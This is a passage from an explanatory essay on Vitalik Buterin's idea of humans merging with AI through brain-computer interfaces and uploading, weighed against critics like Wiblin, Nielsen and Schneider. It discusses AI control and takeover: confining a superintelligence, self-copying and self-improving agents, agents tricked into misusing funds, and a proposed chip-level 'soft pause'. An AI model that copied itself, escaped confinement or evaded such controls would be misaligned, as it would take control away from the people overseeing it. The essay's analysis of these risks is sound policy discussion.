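Because of these dangers, he thinks security-focused open-source developers, who publish their designs for anyone to inspect, should ideally take the lead over closed companies and venture capital funds. He told Zhang, using Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink as an example, that a big company can read your mind if a closed device sends its data to a central server. He wants the hardware and software to be open, and mentioned a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on private data without decrypting it.

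Nielsen doubts that openness would spread control very far. He could in principle rewrite his open-source web browser, but in practice he has to accept it as it is, as nearly everyone does. He thinks technology concentrates control among the people who make the tools, increasingly so as it becomes a larger part of our lives. Open designs would still let outside experts check whether an implant leaks its owner's thoughts, which would help even people who could never modify one.

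Money is a harder problem. Buterin imagined an industry powerful enough to argue with the AI companies, with billions of dollars of venture capital and investment from Middle Eastern countries. Yet he doesn't want venture capital to lead. He told Zhang that open-source projects struggle to make money because anyone can download the results, and proposed funding them with cryptocurrency. Unless cryptocurrency can provide funding on a very large scale, he may have to choose between keeping the industry open and making it influential.

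### How far the technology has come

Buterin told Sina in early 2024 that the best brain-computer interfaces let a trained person type about 60 words per minute, half the speed of a fairly expert typist. A Stanford team had reached a similar speed in 2023, decoding 62 words per minute from the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of illness. This was an enormous gain for her, but it would slow down a healthy person, since ordinary conversation runs at around 150 words per minute. These figures also measure only output from the brain, and sending detailed information into it is much harder.

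Few people have such implants. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. It reported 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026. People with paralysis have used the device to move cursors and play games by thinking. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It plans to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, but at launch it had only a research programme and no device.

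AI can partly make up for a weak brain signal. *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (Kao, 2025) describes a system that reads brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, without surgery, while an AI helps infer what the user is trying to do. With the AI's help, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate, and could move blocks with a robotic arm, which the participant couldn't do without the AI. The system is a small working example of a human and a machine acting together, and it worked better because the AI took over part of the task.

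Most of this work is medical. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that AI-driven brain interfaces will become one of AI's most transformative uses within a decade, and its examples are people who cannot speak, cannot move or have disorders that resist treatment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted that human and artificial intelligence will merge by 2045. Nautilus' *We've Got News for You About Supercharging Your Brain* contrasts forecasts like his with existing devices, which are impressive but far from giving anyone superpowers.

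Uploading is further off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In 2025 another team mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with roughly half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

Simulations have covered more neurons than maps have. In November 2025 a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons. But the team built the simulation from general data about mouse brains, not the wiring of one particular mouse. An upload would have to reproduce one particular person's brain, which has nearly 9,000 times as many neurons as the simulated cortex.

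### McConaghy's bci/acc

Trent McConaghy, who works on the crypto and AI project Ocean, has turned the same hope into a programme he calls brain-computer interface accelerationism, or bci/acc. He discussed it with the podcaster Jim Rutt in *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*. The slogan "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em" appears on another interview, Lukas's *Trent McConaghy*.

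In the slide deck *bci/acc*, McConaghy quickly dismisses the usual answers to AI risk. He argues that people are too gullible to keep a superintelligence confined and that nobody has a way to slow AI down. The remaining option, in his view, is to give humans a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware on which human minds could keep up with AI.

Buterin would begin with products people might buy anyway, such as glasses that show subtitles and headphones that read brain signals. These could let people send messages by thinking them, or record what they see and retrieve it later. He estimates that a computer could give a person at least a hundred times the brain's storage and processing power, but the connection between the two carries too little data to make full use of it. As implants improved that connection, the computer's share of the thinking would grow from much less than the brain's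 to much more, until the person ran entirely on silicon.

McConaghy expects market demand to drive this, because healthy people will want what patients with implants already have. Buterin puts more weight on deliberate choice. Both are concerned about ownership, and McConaghy adapts a crypto saying about private keys, the secret codes that control a person's coins, into "Not your keys, not your thoughts". In his slides, he also insists that the person remains the same throughout, because a bicycle or a keyboard becomes part of whoever uses it. This comparison is least convincing at the stage where the technology does most of the person's thinking, which is also where McConaghy needs it most.

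Others have since taken up the cause. Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (2026) promotes brain-computer interfaces as a way to preserve human agency. It treats better hardware, more brain data and large AI models trained on that data as the levels of a pyramid.

### What Buterin has urged since

In 2026, Buterin has mostly discussed the early steps of his proposal. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, he still mentioned uploading and merging in a February post, as long-term possibilities for people who want to keep up with machines that think millions of times faster than humans. He ruled out a future in which AI sends everyone into "retirement". If merging is optional, he still needs to explain what happens to people who decline it, since they could end up as the pets of those who accept.

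In the same post, he argued that language models "massively scale human judgement", as HODL FM reports. He has long favoured prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and quadratic voting, in which people can cast extra votes on the issues they care about most, though each extra vote costs more than the last. Limited human attention has held these systems back. Nobody can study a thousand funding proposals, but an AI that knew your views could decide most of them and bring you the ten that need thought. Whether this extends or replaces your judgement depends on how often you would have disagreed with its other 990 decisions.

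Later that month he criticised a developer who had described an AI agent that could earn its own money, improve itself and copy itself. In his view, such agents produce "slop" today and will raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous (ForkLog, 2026).

A talk published by Civic AI contrasts AI that helps the mind with a car you are supposed to fall asleep in. To keep agents in check, it recommends deciding in advance what an agent may do alone and what needs a person's approval. An agent with the key to your money, for instance, might be tricked online while buying coffee.

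In the May podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. The conversation also covered the danger of relying too much on automation and why learning and thinking for yourself may matter more as AI improves. This bears on merging with AI because a person who had stopped learning or thinking for themselves would contribute little to the merger.

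By December he was also writing about who holds the technology. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he wants wider access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that he proposes splitting up the weights of AI models. He also supports cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

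## Whether merging would keep humans in control

Buterin wants a person who merges with a computer to direct it, but the computer might do all the important thinking while the slower human contributes little. Some objections to merging are practical, and one of the hardest to answer comes from his own argument about competition. Others concern who would own the technology and how much of the person would survive the merger.

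### A fast connection to a slow brain

A brain-computer interface would speed up communication between a person and a machine, but most of the delay in a serious decision comes from the person's thinking.

Suppose an AI asks someone to approve a plan. The person thinks for 10 seconds and spends another 2 seconds taking in the question and entering an answer. For an AI running a thousand times faster, those 12 seconds are equivalent to 200 minutes. An implant that cuts the 2 seconds to 20 milliseconds shortens the wait to 167 minutes. In general, a better interface reduces only the time spent communicating, so the AI still has to wait while the person thinks.

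| Arrangement | Thinking | Communicating | The AI's wait, in its own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and keyboard | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 200 minutes |
| Brain-computer interface | 10 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 167 minutes |
| Interface, with a brain that thinks twice as fast | 5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 84 minutes |
| Uploaded mind running at the AI's speed | 0.01 seconds | Almost none | 10 seconds |

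The times are invented, but they show where an interface helps. Someone correcting a picture might need half a second to see what is wrong and 2 seconds to fix it with a mouse. The implant would cut the AI's wait from about 42 minutes to under 9. Buterin began with this kind of work, telling 80,000 Hours that getting an AI to draw something specific often takes 20 rounds of erasing and redrawing. An implant would help much less with deciding whether to go to war, because nearly all the time goes into thinking. People would have to keep making decisions of that kind to be more than pets.

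Buterin would reply that the interface is only one step, and that biological enhancement and uploading speed up the thinking itself. Biological enhancement probably can't speed it up enough. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second or so, and even the fastest nerves carry signals at only about 100 metres a second. A genetically enhanced person might reach a much better answer in 10 seconds, but very unlikely in a hundredth of a second. Uploading could in principle make thinking fast enough, if a computer could run a human mind at that speed. The speed argument for merging therefore depends mostly on uploading, the last and most distant step.

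An easier way to reduce the delay would be for the AI to do other work while it waited and for people to decide only the few questions that mattered most. A company's board meets several times a year and still controls who runs the company. But the company's rivals have boards that are about equally slow, and the arrangement would be much harder to keep up against a rival that had no board.

### The bird in the aeroplane

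Buterin argues that competition favours those who let machines decide, which seems to be a problem for merging too. If the human part slows the merged mind down, a competitor can gain an advantage by leaving that part out.

In the 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin, Rob Wiblin called the merging plan a "false hope". He asked Buterin to imagine designing something to fly from New York to London as quickly as possible. Nobody would build it around a bird, because an aeroplane is so much more powerful that the bird would only get in the way. Wiblin thought the human brain would be similarly outdated equipment inside a superintelligence, and that the pressures that led businesses and governments to adopt AI would then lead them to drop the human. To prevent this, somebody would have to ban pure AI and insist on the hybrid at all times, which he called a "heavy lift".

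Buterin answered that intelligence is unlike flight. Flight is easy to specify, so engineers can improve an aeroplane while knowing almost nothing about society, but success in the world often depends on political games. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly through such games, as people learned to deceive each other and to detect deception. On that theory, humans are already well adapted to complicated social life. He added that developers are in a sense already building the aeroplane around a bird, since they train AI on enormous amounts of human-made text and video.

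An AI's use of human training data is weak evidence for keeping a human in the system. It shows that human knowledge is useful to the AI, but the AI can learn from a book without the book's author being part of the system.

The point about politics conflicts with Buterin's comparison to an eight-year-old who owns an adult slave, which assumes that a superintelligence would be far better than us at persuasion. If so, human social skill would not give a merged mind much of an advantage over a pure AI. It might help for a while, when AIs were superhuman at science but still poor at dealing with people. Buterin claimed little more than this, and he immediately asked what competition would do in the longer run.

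A better defence of the hybrid is that people might keep human minds inside their most powerful systems because they want human minds to make the decisions. Airliners would similarly fly faster without passengers, but airlines carry them because that is the purpose of the flight. This argument works where the customers are human and can choose, but much less well in war, where an air force may prefer a drone because it has no pilot to protect.

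Merging could also make a ban on pure AI easier to enforce. If a ban slowed everyone who obeyed it a thousandfold, they would have a very strong reason to cheat. If uploaded minds could run almost as fast as pure AI, obeying might slow them by only 10 per cent, and more countries might accept that. Rivals would still need enforceable rules and some way of catching cheats.

Competition could continue even in a world of only uploaded humans. Buterin raised this point himself, citing Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of uploaded people. Suppose such a society begins with a thousand minds, and only one wants to copy itself. If it and all its copies do so once a year, after ten years there are 1,024 of them and 999 of everyone else. After twenty years they make up more than 99.9 per cent of the population.

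With so many minds competing for work, eventually none has time for leisure, a situation Buterin compared to the lives of early 19th-century factory workers. His deeper concern, which he called "a real fear", was that the minds able to pay for their own computing would be ones that had become less and less conscious. He said that if he lived in such a world, his first instinct might be to board a spacecraft and stay on the frontier at 99 per cent of the speed of light. That might save Buterin, but the minds that competed best would still control the society he left.

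### Whether it would come in time

Wiblin also doubted that merging would come in time. He thought very dangerous AI that was not integrated with humans might well arrive within five or ten years, and that brain-computer interfaces would take longer. McConaghy shares much of this worry, so he wants to speed up work on the interfaces. Rutt recalls in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222* that McConaghy's essay starts by putting superintelligence perhaps three to ten years away. That might be enough time to develop better headsets and implants, but probably not uploading.

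Buterin replied in 2024 that he put some weight on five years, some on 50 and some on 500. He thought it worth doing some work for each case. By then he had become less worried about the five-year case, because AI had seemed to improve less over the previous year than in the year before.

Buterin (2025) gave short timelines much more attention in *d/acc*, a follow-up essay published that January. The criticism he had found most compelling was that AI might match humans within three years and become superintelligent three years after that. In that case, speeding up good technology would not be enough, and somebody would also have to slow dangerous technology. He conceded that in 2023 he had offered no specific way to do this, and now proposed two.

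The first was legal liability, meaning that people would have to pay for harm their AI caused. Buterin would put much of it on users, because they decide what an AI does. A company that might have to pay for an AI's mistakes has a reason to prefer one that keeps checking with its user, which gives developers a reason to build one. He described the result as "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots of science fiction that move with the person inside. Liability could therefore push the market toward the early steps of merging.

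Some users could never pay for a catastrophe, so Buterin would also accept making the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service liable. He also suggests making the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do great harm liable, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. But he admits that liability does not cover armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely to be responsible for a superintelligence disaster. Liability would also be useless after an AI had taken control, because there might be no courts left.

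If liability proved too weak, he would support a second proposal, which Bitcoinist quotes him as calling a global "soft pause" button. It was meant to allow the world's available computing power to be cut by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody would have a practical way to keep one army's machines running while stopping everyone else's. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

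Buterin preferred to target hardware because other rules go out of date quickly. California's AI bill SB-1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model nearly as good as the best for about $6 million. Available computing power had mattered through several generations of AI, and he thought it mattered most in the early versions of each new approach.

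A pause of a year or two still looks short compared with the decades that uploading may need. Buterin argues that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That is believable for air filters or secure software, which people already know how to make, but less so for implants, which surgeons have to monitor in patients for many years, or for altering embryos to be more intelligent, since the children would still take the usual time to grow up.

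He also hopes that present-day AI will speed up research on interfaces. But his pause button would stop all the industrial chips at once, including any that neuroscientists are using, so most of the speedup would have to come before the pause.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and his scheme doesn't cover laptops. If he is right, the button could hold back a dangerous capability for about five years at most, so merging would have to be well advanced before anyone pressed it. This supports speeding up work on interfaces now. But if the five-year estimate holds, he has shown only how to gain a little time, and the defensive technologies would have to provide most of the protection.

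### Who would control the tools

Even if merging arrives in time, it could leave most people with little control. Nielsen fears that humans will end up as "techno-chattel to toolmakers, no matter how benevolent", and doubts that open designs would take much control away from the toolmakers. This would resemble the pet outcome, with human toolmakers in place of the friendly AI.

Buterin considers an answer to his own objection. If everyone had a superintelligence, anyone could ask it to rewrite their tools. A person unhappy with a web browser, or presumably with the software in an implant, would only need to describe a better one.

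Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had used AI to help make an extension for the Chrome browser, a kind of program he had not written in ten years. He said he found AI most helpful in areas where he had little experience. The AI helped him do almost exactly what Nielsen said he could not do in practice, but Buterin is an expert programmer and already knew roughly what to ask for.

Nielsen expects people to recover some control in this way, "but not that much". He points out that specifying what you want takes great skill, as any film director knows. If you asked for an implant that distracts you less, you would have to decide whether it should let through a message from your daughter during a meeting, and whether it should hold back bad news until you have slept. You could let the AI decide, but then the AI, or the company that trained it, would be choosing what you think about. Buterin's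 20 rounds of redrawing a picture suggest that people often learn what they want only by seeing results they don't want, and learning what they want from a mind may take much longer.

The rewriting also works only if the owner is allowed to change the device. Buterin asked Wiblin whether people would want Microsoft and Google, or Huawei, to upload their minds. Yet in 2025 he acknowledged that the leading projects in brain-computer interfaces and related technologies, such as eye tracking, were proprietary. He thought this damaged public trust and encouraged teams to care more about winning their industry than about having the technology ready for superintelligence.

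One of Buterin's remedies is deep funding, a method for directing money to open projects. Each juror answers a few small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, instead of judging what a project is worth to humanity. Competing AI models fill in the remaining comparisons, and the method gives the most weight to whichever combination of models best matches the jurors' answers. Buterin describes this as AIs being the engine and humans the steering wheel. Deep funding could help a donor divide a fixed sum more sensibly, but somebody would still have to provide the money, and the proprietary firms can already raise theirs by promising investors a return.

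Toolmakers do not always abuse their position. Nielsen is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft aren't much worse, since they know far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about East Germans. He also finds it very hard in practice to stop using their products. Leaving a company whose product did half of your thinking would be harder still.

### Whether the person would survive the merger

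One early reader of Buterin's 2023 essay objected online that anyone serious about preserving human values shouldn't install AI connectors in everybody first and promise to protect those values later. The reader wanted to start with people's current lives and values, and to first do no harm.

The order matters because the connector might change the person who later has to judge it. For example, an implant might make dull work so absorbing that after a year its user is content, works late every evening and no longer misses old friends. The user's opinion on whether the implant did any harm would be weak evidence, because the implant has altered the preferences behind that opinion.

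Buterin's general reply to worries about merging is that independent superintelligent AIs make them worse. This is convincing for privacy and inequality, but less so for control. An independent AI could overrule people's values without changing them, but an implant that writes to the brain could change the values themselves. Buterin could answer that a sufficiently persuasive superintelligence could also change people's values without an implant, and his story of the eight-year-old suggests that he would say this. Even then, it is not obvious that implants would be the smaller danger to people's values.

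The philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether the person would survive at all. In *Artificial You* (2019), she examines the idea that a person is a pattern of information, like a program that could run on different machines. Many supporters of uploading rely on a similar idea. She discusses a science fiction story in which a man with a deadly brain condition has his mind copied into an artificial body. The copy wakes up healthy and remembers his life, but the man is still in his old body, dying. If the copy is somebody else while the man is alive, it is hard to see how killing him would turn the copy into him. Buterin's hope of surviving a bomb by restarting from a backup faces the same objection.

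The usual reply is that the change could be gradual. A person who replaced a little of the brain at a time would never exist alongside a copy, and everyone already changes enormously between childhood and old age without any moment at which they become someone else. This answers the problem of the copy but leaves open how much change a person can survive, because many small changes can add up to a very large one.

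A person who merged with a computer could lose control gradually, through changes that might each feel like an ordinary upgrade. Suppose the brain and the computer at first contribute equally to the person's thinking, and the computer's contribution doubles every year while the brain's stays fixed. After ten years, the brain supplies one part in 1,025 of the thinking.

The biological part of a merged mind could still direct the whole, even if it did only a tiny share of the computing. The hypothalamus, which helps to govern hunger and thirst, takes up well under 1 per cent of the human brain and strongly influences what the rest does. But evolution built the rest of the brain around such drives, whereas engineers would have to design the machine part to stay under the human part's control, even after the machine part had become far more intelligent. That is close to the problem of controlling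 a separate superintelligence, which merging was meant to avoid.

Schneider's question may matter less to someone who cares mainly about humanity's future than to the person about to upload. A world run by copies that remembered human lives and cared about the same things might still count as shaped by human values, even if none of the originals survived. But Buterin also hopes to see the future himself.

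In the early steps of merging, someone who uses eye-tracking glasses or a headset can at least take them off for a month and see whether they still want the same things. An uploaded person couldn't do this, because they would have no brain to go back to.
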